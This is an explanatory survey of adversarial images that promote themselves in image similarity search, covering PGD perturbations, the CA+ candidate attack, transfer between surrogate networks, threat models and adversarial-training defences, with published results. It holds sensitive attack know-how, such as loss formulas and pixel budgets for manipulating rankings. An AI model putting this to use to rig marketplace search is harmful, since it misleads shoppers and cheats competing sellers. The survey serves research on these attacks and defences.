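# Adversarial images that promote themselves in image similarity search

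## How image search ranks a gallery and what an inserted image can change

Image similarity search takes a query, which is either a picture or a typed phrase, and finds the images that best match it in a stored collection called the gallery. Each image in the gallery is a candidate. Online shops offer this kind of search so that a customer can photograph a lamp and find similar lamps on sale. Video surveillance uses a variant, person re-identification, to find one pedestrian in the recordings of many cameras.

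A program ranks the gallery using the images' pixel values. Anyone who can add an image to the gallery can therefore try to change its pixels, by amounts a person would hardly notice, so that it ranks higher in searches where it does not belong. Researchers have studied these candidate-side attacks since 2019. They have often asked whether the promotion still works when the search system uses a different neural network from the one the attacker worked with, or when the attacker does not know what people will search for.

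### From pixels to a ranked list

An image similarity search system uses a neural network called an embedding model to convert each image into a vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers. The model is trained to give images with similar content vectors that are close together. The system computes vectors for the whole gallery in advance. When a query image arrives, the system computes its vector, sorts the gallery by how close each image's vector is to it, and shows the first few images.

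In image-to-image search the query is a picture, so one network handles both the query and the gallery. Text-to-image search needs a second network for the text, and the two networks must share a vector space. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known model of this type. OpenAI trained it on pairs of images and captions, pulling the vectors of each true pair together and pushing those of mismatched pairs apart. The vector for "a dog on a beach" is therefore close to the vectors for photographs of dogs on beaches, and the system can rank pictures against a text query the same way it ranks them against a picture.

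Most systems measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors: cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, and it does not depend on the vectors' lengths. Other systems use Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the two points. For vectors of length 1, both measures give the same ranking, because ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so a larger cosine always means a smaller distance. Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, trained ranking models with each measure and found them almost equally vulnerable, with the Euclidean models slightly more susceptible to weak attacks.

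The ranking depends only on the order of the scores, and the raw values can be misleading. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) measured average cosines in ImageBind, a model from Meta that embeds six types of data. The average was 0.311 between an image and its own caption, 0.014 between a random image and texts in general, and 0.292 between a random image and other images. In ImageBind, then, a cosine of 0.3 is a good match between an image and a text but unremarkable between two images. An image reaches the top of the results if it is closer to the query than the images currently there, even if it is still far from the query.

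### How a small change to the pixels moves the vector

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified sample that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. This definition comes from work on classifiers, where the attacker pushes an image across the boundary between two labels, but a search system assigns no labels. In *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2019) noted that an image can cross a class boundary while keeping nearly the same distances to other images, which would leave the ranking intact, so they attacked the distances directly. In their opening illustration, small perturbations to two gallery images cut the query's similarity to a picture of the right person from 0.829 to 0.105 and raised its similarity to a picture of a wrong person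 from 0.120 to 0.803.

The attacker starts from an image x, say a product photograph, and adds a perturbation δ. The perturbation budget ε caps the change to any single pixel value, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. A common budget is 16/255, which lets each colour value move by at most 16 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, about 6% of the range. The cap keeps the picture recognisable as the advertisement or product that the attacker wants people to see, and it makes a moderator less likely to notice something odd. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker who only wants to wreck the search doesn't need the cap.

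The standard way to find δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the embedding model's weights to compute which way to change each pixel value to bring the vector nearer to its target, and takes a small step in that direction. It then clips every value back into the budget and repeats the process. Zhou and colleagues used 10 to 30 iterations in their experiments, and Zhang and colleagues used 1,000.

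### What the attacker knows about the model

PGD needs the model's weights. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the weights of the victim model, which is the model the search system uses. NIST defines the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, but in research on image search it usually means knowing only the weights. For example, the white-box attacker in Zhang and colleagues doesn't know the other images in the gallery or the exact queries.

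A black-box attacker, who lacks the model's weights, can find a perturbation in two ways. The first is to compute it on a surrogate model, often a public one, or on several at once, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also affects the victim model. According to research that NIST reviews, transfer depends on the victim's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. The second way is to submit many trial images to the victim's API and keep the changes that help. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 queries per image.

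How often a real attacker has the right weights is debatable. *ImageAuditor* (2026), which tests whether an outsider can tell if a given image is in a system's database, assumes access to the embedding model by default, on the grounds that deployed systems that retrieve images for a language model overwhelmingly use off-the-shelf CLIP variants, because training a custom model is expensive and rarely improves the results. It cites six works in support, which is some evidence but not a comprehensive survey of commercial search engines. Zhang and colleagues add that attackers can extract models or obtain them through breaches, and that security should not depend on secrecy anyway. But an attacker who knows that a system uses CLIP may not know which variant. The image search application from the vector-database company Pinecone that Zhang and colleagues tested used a proprietary one, so an attacker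 who correctly guessed CLIP would still have had the wrong weights.

### One search or every later search

The first attacks on image retrieval altered the query, the picture a user searches with. *Query Attack via Opposite-Direction Feature* (2018) perturbed the query so that the system returned wrong matches. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (2018) looked for a single perturbation that would spoil the results for many queries, and tried it on Google Images.

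Zhou and colleagues use online retail to illustrate attacks on the candidate image and on the query image. In the candidate attack, a malicious seller perturbs the photograph of his own product. In the query attack, a dishonest advertising company intercepts the shopper's photograph and perturbs it before it reaches the shop. Both attacks use the same formula, with the roles of query and candidate swapped.

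The interceptor has the query and can fit the perturbation to it, but must tamper with each search separately. Even a universal perturbation has to be added to every query picture. The seller alters his image once, and it is a candidate in every later search until somebody removes it. However, he can't choose those searches, and a perturbation that brings his shoe close to one shopper's photograph may do nothing for the next shopper, who photographs another shoe in another light. The Candidate Attack of Zhou and colleagues, CA+, raises one candidate's rank for a chosen set of queries. Later researchers have looked for adversarial hubs, which are inserted images that rank high for a great many queries the attacker has never seen.

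Zhang and colleagues argue that text-to-image search gives attackers another reason to perturb a candidate image rather than the query. A changed word is much easier to notice than a slight change in pixel values, so a typed query leaves little room for hidden tampering.

Zhou and colleagues also considered a seller who lowers a competitor's product in the ranking by perturbing its image, which requires write access to the competitor's listing. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of attacks on automated shopping agents, assumes a merchant who has full control over his own product image but none over competitors' images or the platform's code. Such a merchant can raise his own product in the ranking, and competitors fall only because he overtakes them.

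### How far up is far enough

Papers on these attacks report success using different measures. Normalised rank, which Zhou and colleagues use, is an image's position in the ranking divided by the size of the gallery. The top of the ranking is near 0%, and a random candidate averages 50% over random queries. The inserted image's R@k is the share of queries for which it appears among the first k results. Its median rank is the position it reaches or beats in half of the queries.

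An image with a good normalised rank can still appear too far down the results to matter much to a user. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images, the strongest CA+ attack moved candidates from an average normalised rank of 50% to 1.3% for one chosen query. In the gallery of 10,000 images, 1.3% is place 130, which would be on the seventh page of a site that shows 20 results per page. The same 1.3% would be about place 3 in a gallery of 200 and place 13,000 in a gallery of a million.

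In one black-box test by Zhang and colleagues, the inserted image ranked well above chance but rarely reached the first page of ten results. Its median rank in a gallery of 5,000 photographs was about 597, inside the top 12%, where chance would give 2,500. The perturbation also made the image more likely to appear in the first ten results, but only for 1.1% of queries, compared with about 0.2% by chance. Average ranks can also make an image look less visible than it is, since a few very poor positions can spoil the average of an image that usually comes first. For a seller, the most useful measure is R@k, with k no larger than the number of results that people look at.

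R@k also has an older meaning in retrieval research: how much of the relevant material a system finds within the first k results. Operators who watch only this figure could miss an attack, because one inserted image takes up only one of the first ten results. When Zhang and colleagues added their image to the photograph gallery, the system's R@10 with ImageBind fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%.

### Who can alter a gallery

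Sellers are the attackers usually considered, because a marketplace needs them to upload pictures. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of attacks on machine learning, describes an e-commerce site where several sellers offer the same product and a model picks the best photograph for the shared catalogue entry. A seller can upload variants, watch which one the site picks and refine the next attempt. That model scores image quality rather than similarity to a query, but it gives sellers the same access and the same feedback, even if they don't have its weights. Zhang and colleagues also include people who post on social media or other sites with user-generated content. Contributors to any other image collection open to the public belong on the list too.

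Much of the work on person re-identification makes the opposite assumption. In *Multi-Expert Adversarial Attack Detection in Person Re-identification Using Context Inconsistency*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) allow the attacker to perturb only queries, reasoning that galleries are very large and usually secured, and that attacking many gallery images takes a lot of time. *Beyond Universal Person Re-ID Attack* (2019) also treats the gallery as large and inaccessible. *advPattern* (2019) rules out digital changes to both queries and gallery images, so its attacker wears a printed pattern instead.

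Bai and colleagues perturbed gallery images of pedestrians, citing the risk that criminals might hide themselves in a database this way. They also tested the reverse, in which a perturbed picture of one person rises to the top of a search for another.

A gallery's large size hinders an attacker who wants every search to fail, since they would have to spoil thousands of images, but it offers little protection against promotion, which needs only one. Whether outsiders can add images depends on the system. A police archive may well be closed to them, while a marketplace is designed to accept images from sellers. Even a closed archive can receive an attacker's image if cameras supply it. In the system that *advPattern* describes, new camera images are continuously added to the gallery, so a person in a specially printed shirt can insert an altered image by walking past a camera. It is therefore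 realistic to assume that an attacker can insert an image in product search and user-generated content, but for surveillance this assumption must be justified case by case.

### The four cases

Attackers with access to the gallery can differ in whether their surrogate is the victim's own model and whether they know the queries, which gives four cases.

| | Same model | Different model |
|---|---|---|
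| **Known queries** | The attacker has the victim's weights and aims at particular queries, such as a stock photograph that many shoppers search with. | The attacker aims at particular queries but computes the perturbation on a surrogate. |
| **Unknown queries** | The attacker has the weights and wants to reach searches that strangers will make later. | The attacker has neither the weights nor the queries. |

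"Known" here means that the attacker computed the image for the same queries the researchers then tested it on. When the queries are unknown, the attacker may still have some information about them. Zhang and colleagues say an attacker has "exact knowledge" if he has a small sample of real user queries (100 out of 25,000 in their main experiment), even though nearly all the test queries are new to him. A weaker attacker has only proxy queries, such as captions from a public dataset that resemble what users might type. A seller on a platform that discloses neither its model nor its search logs has to use proxy queries and a surrogate model, which is the case in the bottom right corner of the table.

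## 2019–2020: the first attacks that raise a gallery image's rank

The first research on promoting gallery images studied the easiest of the four cases, in which the attacker has the victim model's weights and chooses the queries. Bai and colleagues worked with pictures of pedestrians in 2019, and Zhou and colleagues with digits, clothes and products for sale in 2020. Both groups trained their own victim models, each on a single dataset, and most were small even by the standards of the time. CLIP did not yet exist, and every query was an image.

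### Pulling a pedestrian's picture towards a probe

Researchers in person re-identification call the query a probe. Bai and colleagues took the distance between the probe and a gallery image as the quantity to attack. For a probe p, a gallery image x and an embedding model f, this is the squared Euclidean distance

d(p, x) = ‖f(p) − f(x)‖².

In their targeted attack, x shows a different person from p, and the attacker wants the distance to shrink. Each step changes the pixels of x as follows:

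x ← Clip( x − α · sign(∂d(p, x)/∂x) ).

This is a PGD step that keeps only the sign of the derivative, so each pixel value moves by the same step size, α, in the direction that shortens the distance. Changing the minus to a plus gives the non-targeted attack, which moves a picture of the right person away from the probe. The budget was 5 on the scale from 0 to 255, the step size was 1, and the attack took about six steps.

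The experiments used two standard collections of surveillance images. Market-1501 has 3,368 query images and 19,732 test images of 751 people. DukeMTMC-reID, recorded with eight cameras, has 2,228 query images and 17,661 gallery images. The attacked models included four ordinary networks, three trained to classify people by identity and one trained by comparing images.

Bai and colleagues published examples of the targeted attack but no averages. One example is the wrong person's picture in their opening illustration, and another is a ranked list for a woman's picture, in which perturbed pictures of men took many of the top places. These examples show that the attack can work, but not how often it does or how many places a typical picture gains.

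The paper's averages are for the non-targeted attack and are given as mean average precision, which reaches 100% when all pictures of the right person rank above everyone else's. The attack lowered the first of the four networks from 77.5% to 0.4% on Market-1501 and from 67.7% to 0.2% on DukeMTMC-reID. Repeating small steps worked much better than taking a single large one, which left 7.1% on Market-1501. An ordinary attack on the network's classification of people, using the same iterative method, left 52.9%.

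So a change of 5/255 can move an image's vector a long way. This is only indirect evidence for promotion, because a promoted image must end up near one particular point, while an image evading a probe can move away in any direction.

The formula also has no term for rank. It reduces the image's distance to one probe, which is enough when there is only one, because an image that moves closer to the probe can't fall in the ranking. An attacker who cares about several queries also needs a rule for weighing a gain on one against a loss on another.

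### From a wanted order to a loss

Zhou and colleagues started from the rank itself. Let Rank(q, c) be the place of candidate c in the search for query q. Their Candidate Attack, CA+, looks for the perturbation δ that makes the sum of the ranks over a chosen set of queries Q as small as possible:

minimise Σ_{q∈Q} Rank(q, c + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

with every pixel value staying in its valid range.

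PGD can't solve this problem directly. A rank is a whole number that jumps by one when the candidate's vector passes another candidate. A slight movement of the vector usually leaves the rank unchanged, so the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate which direction to move.

The way round this is to write the wanted order as inequalities. Candidate c ranks ahead of candidate x for query q when d(q, c) < d(q, x). To come first for every query in Q, c must satisfy this inequality for every q and for every other candidate x in the gallery X. CA+ gives each broken inequality a penalty equal to the amount by which it is broken, and adds the penalties up:

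L(c) = Σ_{q∈Q} Σ_{x∈X} [ d(q, c) − d(q, x) ]₊

The brackets [·]₊ turn negative values into zero, so an inequality that already holds adds nothing to the sum. Unlike the rank, this sum changes smoothly enough for PGD to minimize it.

CA+ takes its penalty from the triplet loss, which is commonly used to train embedding models. The triplet loss compares a query with a matching image and a non-matching one, and penalises the model unless the match is closer to the query than the non-match by at least a margin β. CA+ drops the margin because the attacker only needs the image to rank ahead of the other candidates, by any amount.

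Zhou and colleagues ran PGD for 10 iterations at ε = 0.01 and 30 at ε = 0.3, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

The gradient of L has a simple form. Each broken inequality for a query q contributes the gradient of d(q, c), and each satisfied one contributes nothing. If n(q) is the number of candidates still ahead of c for that query, then

∇L = Σ_{q∈Q} n(q) · ∇d(q, c).

For a single query, n(q) only scales the gradient, and PGD uses only the gradient's sign. CA+ therefore moves the pixels in the same direction as the targeted attack on pedestrians until the image has passed every other candidate. The two methods differ when there are several queries. A query with 5,000 candidates still ahead of the image then gets a hundred times the weight of a query with 50 ahead, and a query for which the image already ranks first gets no weight.

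The attacker needs the vectors of the other candidates to compute n(q), so CA+ as written assumes knowledge of the gallery as well as of the weights and the queries. The gallery is probably the easiest of the three for a seller to obtain, because a shop shows its product pictures to everyone. A sample of these pictures would give a fair estimate of the weights.

### Two queries on a circle

To illustrate the loss, suppose that all vectors have length 1 and lie in a plane, so that each can be described by an angle. The distance between two vectors θ degrees apart is then 2 sin(θ/2). The two queries are at 0° and 60°, the gallery has candidates at 20° and 40°, and the inserted image starts at −70°.

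For the query at 0°, the candidates are at distances 0.35 and 0.68 and the inserted image is at 1.15, so both inequalities are broken. The loss is (1.15 − 0.35) + (1.15 − 0.68), or about 1.26 using the unrounded distances. If the attacker cares only about this query, he can move the image to 10°, where its distance is 0.17. This puts it closer than both candidates and reduces the loss to 0.

For the query at 60°, however, an image at 10° is 50° away and ranks last. The attacker who wants both queries has to look at the total:

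| Inserted image at | Place for query at 0° | Place for query at 60° | Loss for query at 0° | Loss for query at 60° | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −70° | 3 | 3 | 1.26 | 2.59 | 3.86 |
| 10° | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 30° | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.34 |

At 30° the image ranks second for both queries, and the total loss is about half of what it is at 10°. The minimum loss, 0.337, is at 20° or 40°, where the inserted image is at the same position as an existing candidate and ties with it. No position gives a total loss of 0, because the image ranks first for one query only when it is between −20° and 20°, and for the other only when it is between 40° and 80°.

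The inserted image has an average rank of 2 at both 10° and 30°. A shopper who looks only at the first result would see it in one of the two searches at 10° and in neither at 30°. A seller would therefore choose 10°, but the loss is lower at 30°.

### Results on digits, clothes and product photographs

Zhou and colleagues tested CA+ on three datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels in size, and Fashion-MNIST contains clothing pictures in the same format. For each, the gallery was the 10,000 test images, and the attacked network had two convolutional layers and one further layer. The third dataset, Stanford Online Products, has 120,000 colour photographs of about 23,000 products from eBay. The standard split keeps about half the photographs for testing, so the gallery had roughly 60,000 images. The attacked network for this dataset was ResNet-18, which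 has 18 layers.

The researchers ran one attack on each gallery image to raise its rank for 1, 2, 5 or 10 queries. They drew the queries at random from the same gallery, so a query usually showed something quite different from the candidate. Without an attack, the mean normalised rank was 50%. The table gives the mean after the attack, and its last column converts the ten-query result into a place in the ranking.

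| Gallery | ε | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 10 queries | Average place, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10,000) | 0.01 | 44.6% | 45.4% | 47.4% | 47.9% | 4,790 |
| | 0.03 | 33.4% | 37.3% | 41.9% | 43.9% | 4,390 |
| | 0.1 | 12.7% | 17.4% | 24.4% | 30.0% | 3,000 |
| | 0.3 | 2.1% | 9.1% | 13.0% | 17.9% | 1,790 |
| Fashion-MNIST (10,000) | 0.01 | 36.6% | 39.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% | 4,480 |
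| | 0.03 | 19.7% | 25.4% | 31.7% | 35.6% | 3,560 |
| | 0.1 | 3.7% | 10.5% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 2,270 |
| | 0.3 | 1.3% | 9.4% | 16.0% | 21.5% | 2,150 |
| Online Products (about 60,000) | 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 1,560 |
| | 0.03 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 900 |
| | 0.06 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 900 |

For a single query, a budget of ε = 0.01, which lets a colour value change by less than three steps out of 255, raised the average product photograph from the middle of the gallery to about the first 30 places. The same budget had very little effect on the small greyscale pictures, where the attacker needed ε = 0.3, almost a third of the whole brightness range, to raise digits to 210th place on average. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that larger budgets make the perturbation easier to see. One handwritten 7 did much better than average, rising from 2,576th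 place to 1st in a search with a handwritten 9.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that models trained on harder datasets are easier to attack, and they expected models in real use to be easier still. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the same work, adds input size as a second explanation. An attacker can adjust 150,528 values in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, compared with 784 in an MNIST digit, and many tiny changes that work in the same direction can add up to a large movement of the vector. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because the product and digit tests differed in dataset, input size and network.

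The 2021 version also repeated the attack with newly trained models and two more datasets, photographs of birds and of cars. For a single query and a budget of 8/255, Zhou and colleagues reported mean ranks of 0.0% for birds, 0.2% for cars and 0.1% for products. The strong single-query result therefore did not depend on one trained network.

The effect of the training loss was less clear. Zhou and colleagues reported that models trained with contrastive loss, which works on pairs of images rather than triplets, resist attack better. Their figures for CA+ with one query support this only at larger budgets. On MNIST, with cosine distance at ε = 0.3, the attack reached 5.8% on the contrastive model and 2.1% on the triplet model. At ε = 0.1 the triplet model resisted better, with 12.7% against 9.7%, as it did at the two smaller budgets. On Fashion-MNIST the contrastive model already resisted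 better at ε = 0.1, with 4.8% against 3.7%, and did worse only at the two smaller budgets.

They also looked for one perturbation that would promote many different candidates for the same query. On MNIST, they computed it from 5% of the gallery and tested it on a different 5%. These new candidates reached an average rank of 18.5%, against 2.1% when the attacker fitted a perturbation to each candidate separately. A seller with a large catalogue could in principle reuse such a perturbation on new pictures, but only for the same query, and the pictures would rank considerably lower than with separately fitted perturbations.

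### Why more queries make promotion harder

Promotion weakened in every row of the table as the number of queries grew. Zhou and colleagues suspected this happened because one candidate can't be close to two queries that are far apart, and because PGD may fail to find the best compromise.

The first cause follows from the triangle inequality. Let r₁ be the distance from the first query to its nearest candidate in the gallery, and r₂ the same distance for the second query. An inserted image c that comes first for both must be closer than r₁ to one and closer than r₂ to the other. The path from q₁ to q₂ by way of c can't be shorter than the direct path, and so

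d(q₁, q₂) ≤ d(q₁, c) + d(c, q₂) < r₁ + r₂.

In the example on the circle, the queries are at distance 1 from each other and r₁ + r₂ is 0.69, so no perturbation could rank one image first for both, whatever its budget. Adding dimensions to the vectors would not change this.

An attacker who only needs to reach the first 20 results has an easier task, because the same condition then uses the distance to the 20th candidate instead of the nearest. A more crowded gallery makes the task harder, because the nearest candidates are closer to each query. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since even where a suitable point exists, the attacker may not be able to move the image's vector there within the budget.

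The results at larger budgets fit this account, because a larger budget should have helped more if the budget were the main obstacle. On product photographs, doubling the budget ε from 0.03 to 0.06 left the average for ten queries at 1.5%. On Fashion-MNIST, tripling it from 0.1 to 0.3 improved the average for one query from 3.7% to 1.3%, but for ten queries only from 22.7% to 21.5%.

PGD may still explain part of the plateau. At ε = 0.3 the attack took 30 steps of 0.01, so a pixel value could change by the full 0.3 only if all 30 steps moved it in the same direction. That is unlikely when the queries call for different changes. A longer run might have found better compromises on the greyscale pictures, and the published experiments don't rule this out. The explanation is weaker for the product photographs, where the steps added up to about twice the allowed change.

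The make-up of a gallery also affects how much a compromise worsens the inserted image's rank. Each digit accounts for about a tenth of MNIST, so if the inserted image comes just after all the nines for a query that shows a 9, it ranks at about 10%, behind a thousand images. Stanford Online Products has about five photographs of each product, so an image just outside the matching group may rank behind only those five in a gallery of 60,000. This is probably one reason the averages for ten queries look so much better on products than on digits, and it makes normalised ranks hard to compare between datasets.

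The use of greyscale pictures can't fully explain the conflict between queries, because the conflict was as severe on large colour photographs. In the 2021 experiments on cars, Zhou and colleagues used the same ResNet-18 design as on products and a budget of only 2/255. The attack worked very well for a single query, with a mean rank of 0.5%, but the mean rank was 10.9% for two queries and 26.6% for ten.

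All these tests used random queries, which make the attack harder. Ten random MNIST queries contain six or seven different digits on average. A shoe seller mainly wants to appear when people search with photographs of shoes, and the vectors of those photographs should lie closer together than the vectors of a shoe, a lamp and a bicycle. When the query vectors are closer together, the inequality above allows one image to rank higher across several searches.

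The opposite attack, which lowers a candidate's rank, provides some support for this. Zhou and colleagues tested it on queries for which the candidate already ranked in the top 1%, so the queries resembled one another. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the attack pushed the candidate down to 93.9% for one query and 92.9% for ten. They attributed the small difference to the similarity of the queries. But the comparison is imperfect, because it is much easier for an image to be far from many points at once than close to them. Neither paper tested promotion for a set of similar queries, which is the case closest to what a seller would want.

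### What a mean rank leaves open

Zhou and colleagues measured promotion only by mean normalised rank and did not report how often the inserted image appeared among the first 10 or 20 results.

For one query on product photographs, the mean still gives a useful guarantee. A mean that rounds to 0.0% is below 0.05%, which is an average place of about 30 at most in a gallery of 60,000. The image must therefore have ranked in the first 60 in at least half of the trials, or the average would have been higher. Many of these images may well have ranked first, but the mean doesn't show how many did. For digits at the largest budget, the average place was 210, so we know only that at least half of the images ranked in the first 420.

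Very different results can produce the same mean rank over ten queries. An average of 2.6% on the product photographs is about place 1,560. An image that ranked 1,560th in every search would have this average, and no shopper would see it. An image that came first in nine searches and 15,600th in the tenth would have about the same average, but it would be a great success for the seller. R@10 would be 0% for the first image and 90% for the second. The weights in CA+ work against the second outcome because they give the most influence to the queries for which the image is still far down. An attacker willing to give up one search to rank high in the other nine could leave that query out of the set and run the attack again.

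Zhou and colleagues also tested each image only on the queries they had fitted it to, including in the ten-query experiments. A perturbation fitted to ten photographs may work because of details that another photograph of the same object doesn't share. From 2024 onwards, researchers working on this problem aimed the image at the average vector of many sample queries and tested it on queries that were new to the attacker.

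## 2020–2021: first tests on other models, and training models to resist

CA+ used gradients from the same network that ranked the gallery. A seller who doesn't have that network's weights must compute the perturbation on another network and hope it still works on the shop's. Zhou and colleagues tested whether it does, using images of digits and clothes. They also looked for a way to train ranking networks so that CA+ gains less.

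### Transfer between three small networks

The tests used three networks: C2F1, the small network from the earlier digit experiments; LeNet, an older and simpler network for reading digits; and ResNet-18, which is much larger than either. Zhou and colleagues trained all three on the same images, used one network to compute a perturbation for a query, and used another to rank the perturbed candidate for the same query. The direct attack on C2F1 reached 2.1%, the same as in the earlier experiment at ε = 0.3, so these results appear to be for the largest budget.

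A perturbation computed on C2F1 raised the average digit from 50% to 31.3% when ResNet-18 did the ranking. An attack computed on ResNet-18 itself reached 2.2%. In a gallery of 10,000 that is place 3,130 instead of place 220. The share of the direct attack's gain that survives the change of network is

(50 − transferred rank) / (50 − direct rank) = (50 − 31.3) / (50 − 2.2) ≈ 39%.

The table gives this share for every pair. "Direct" is the mean rank when the attacker has the victim's own weights.

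| Surrogate → victim | MNIST direct | MNIST transferred | Gain kept | Fashion-MNIST direct | Fashion-MNIST transferred | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet → C2F1 | 2.1% | 35.1% | 31% | 1.3% | 41.0% | 18% |
| LeNet → ResNet-18 | 2.2% | 34.3% | 33% | 1.7% | 44.3% | 12% |
| C2F1 → LeNet | 16.6% | 28.6% | 64% | 16.0% | 38.6% | 34% |
| C2F1 → ResNet-18 | 2.2% | 31.3% | 39% | 1.7% | 40.3% | 20% |
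| ResNet-18 → LeNet | 16.6% | 24.4% | 77% | 16.0% | 39.2% | 32% |
| ResNet-18 → C2F1 | 2.1% | 27.0% | 48% | 1.3% | 34.3% | 32% |

ResNet-18 was the best surrogate on digits, and LeNet was the worst on both datasets. On digits, other networks' perturbations also affected LeNet the most. The 64% and 77% for LeNet overstate this effect because they are fractions of a small gain, as even the direct attack on LeNet reached only 16.6%. If we divide by the gain on the surrogate instead of the victim, all six digit pairs fall between 39% and 54%. By that measure, LeNet was a weak surrogate mostly because the attack gained little on LeNet itself.

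Zhou and colleagues concluded that ResNet-18 is less susceptible to attack than the smaller networks, but the CA+ results only partly support this. When the networks were attacked directly, ResNet-18's result was almost the same as C2F1's. On digits, ResNet-18 was slightly more susceptible than C2F1 to perturbations transferred from LeNet, though on clothes it resisted transferred perturbations best.

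Attacks transferred about half as well on clothes as on digits, with an average share of 25% against 49%, even though clothes were easier to promote by direct attack. So in this one comparison, the earlier conclusion that models trained on harder datasets are easier to attack doesn't hold for an attacker without the weights.

Knowing the victim model's design also helps little. Zhou and colleagues trained three copies of C2F1 on digits, with the same layers but different weights, and tested perturbations made on one copy against the others. The candidates reached mean ranks between 22.6% and 27.9%, which is 47% to 57% of the gain from attacking the model directly. Perturbations made on ResNet-18, which has a different design, had kept 48% of that gain on C2F1. So the difference in weights alone removed about half the gain.

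These conditions favoured the attacker because the surrogate and the victim had learned from the same training images, which a seller would rarely have, and the budget was very large. There was no transfer test on the product photographs, where the direct attack had needed only tiny changes, and we can't tell from the small greyscale pictures how much of that promotion would transfer to another network.

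As with the direct attacks, the mean rank doesn't show how many images reached the top. A mean rank of 31.3% could occur with an R@10 of 0% or of about 37%.

### Fitting one image to several networks

Bai and colleagues had described the same problem for pictures of pedestrians in 2019. They proposed computing the perturbation on several networks at once. For K networks f₁ to f_K, the attacker minimises the average distance between the probe p and the gallery image x:

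D(p, x) = (1/K) Σₖ ‖fₖ(p) − fₖ(x)‖².

A change that shortens the distance in only one network contributes little to this average, so PGD tends to find changes that work in all of them. Bai and colleagues expected such changes to be more likely to work in a network the attacker has never seen, because research on classifiers had found that using several surrogates improved transfer considerably. Attacks on classifiers can average the networks' outputs, but re-identification networks may produce outputs of different lengths, so the method averages distances instead.

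Their experiments default to the non-targeted attack, which hides a picture instead of promoting it, so its transfer results don't show how well promotion transfers. In the digit experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a perturbation computed on LeNet to raise a candidate kept 31% of the gain on C2F1. When the aim was to lower a candidate, its rank fell only from 2.1% to 10.0%, compared with 93.9% for the direct attack, so about 9% of the effect survived. The starting positions differ, so the two shares are hard to compare exactly, but the gap is large.

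### One perturbation for many pictures

An attacker can also change the picture instead of the network. To find the shared perturbation for digits described earlier, Zhou and colleagues added up the CA+ loss L over a whole set C of candidates:

minimise Σ_{c∈C} L(c + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The digits used to compute δ reached a mean rank of 18.1%, barely better than the 18.5% for new digits, so δ depends very little on the particular pictures chosen. Zhou and colleagues suggest this may be because digits of the same class look so alike.

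They call the new digits "unseen", but the word refers only to the candidates. The query and the network were the same for both groups. The result therefore doesn't show whether the attack works on searches the attacker can't predict or transfers to another model.

How much less effective a shared perturbation is than one fitted to each picture depends on how the network was trained. For a network trained on clothes with Euclidean distance and contrastive loss, the shared perturbation brought the candidates used to compute it to 5.8%, compared with 5.7% for perturbations fitted to each picture. New candidates reached 9.6%. This gap between the candidates used to compute the perturbation and new ones was wider than on digits, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the greater variety within each type of clothing.

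### Training on the largest shifts

The usual way to make a network resist such perturbations is adversarial training, which teaches the network to handle perturbed images correctly by including them in its training. Bai and colleagues tried a simple version in 2019. They trained a network, generated perturbed copies of its training images once by attacking it, and trained a new network on the originals and copies together. They report that the new network closely matched the first on clean galleries and did much better on perturbed ones. But the perturbed copies were fitted to the first network, and an attacker who has the new network's weights can compute new perturbations against it.

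Zhou and colleagues recompute the perturbations throughout training. Their first attempt perturbed images to make the triplet loss as large as possible, and training failed to converge, possibly because these examples were too hard. They then looked for something that all their ranking attacks have in common. Whether the aim is to raise or lower a candidate, the attacker must move a vector a long way, so a network whose vectors barely move should resist every attack. Each training step works as follows:

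1. Take a query image, a matching image and a non-matching one.
2. For each of the three, use PGD to find the perturbation within the budget that moves its vector furthest from where it started, in any direction.
3. Replace the three images with their perturbed versions and compute the ordinary triplet loss.
4. Update the network's weights, then repeat with new images and new perturbations.

The attacker again had white-box access and computed each perturbation on the defended network itself. On digits at ε = 0.3, CA+ with one query raised images only to 30.7% from the top of the ranking, compared with 2.1% on the undefended network. On clothes, it raised them to 32.5% instead of 1.3%.

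The defence was much weaker on product photographs. At ε = 0.01, the average candidate rose to 7.5% of the way down the ranking, about place 4,500 in a gallery of 60,000, compared with the top 30 before the defence. It reached 0.7% at ε = 0.03 and 0.1%, or place 60, at ε = 0.06 (about 15/255). The defence helped more against an attacker targeting ten queries at once, moving the average candidate from 1.5% to 9.7% at the largest budget.

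The defence makes ordinary searches less accurate. Clean R@1, the share of queries for which the first result is a correct match when nobody attacks, fell from 99.1% to 98.3% on digits and from 88.8% to 79.6% on clothes. On products it fell from 63.1% to 46.4%, so a shop using this defence would lose the right first result in about one search in six. A seller with the model's weights and a budget of 0.06 could still promote a picture to around place 60 for one query.

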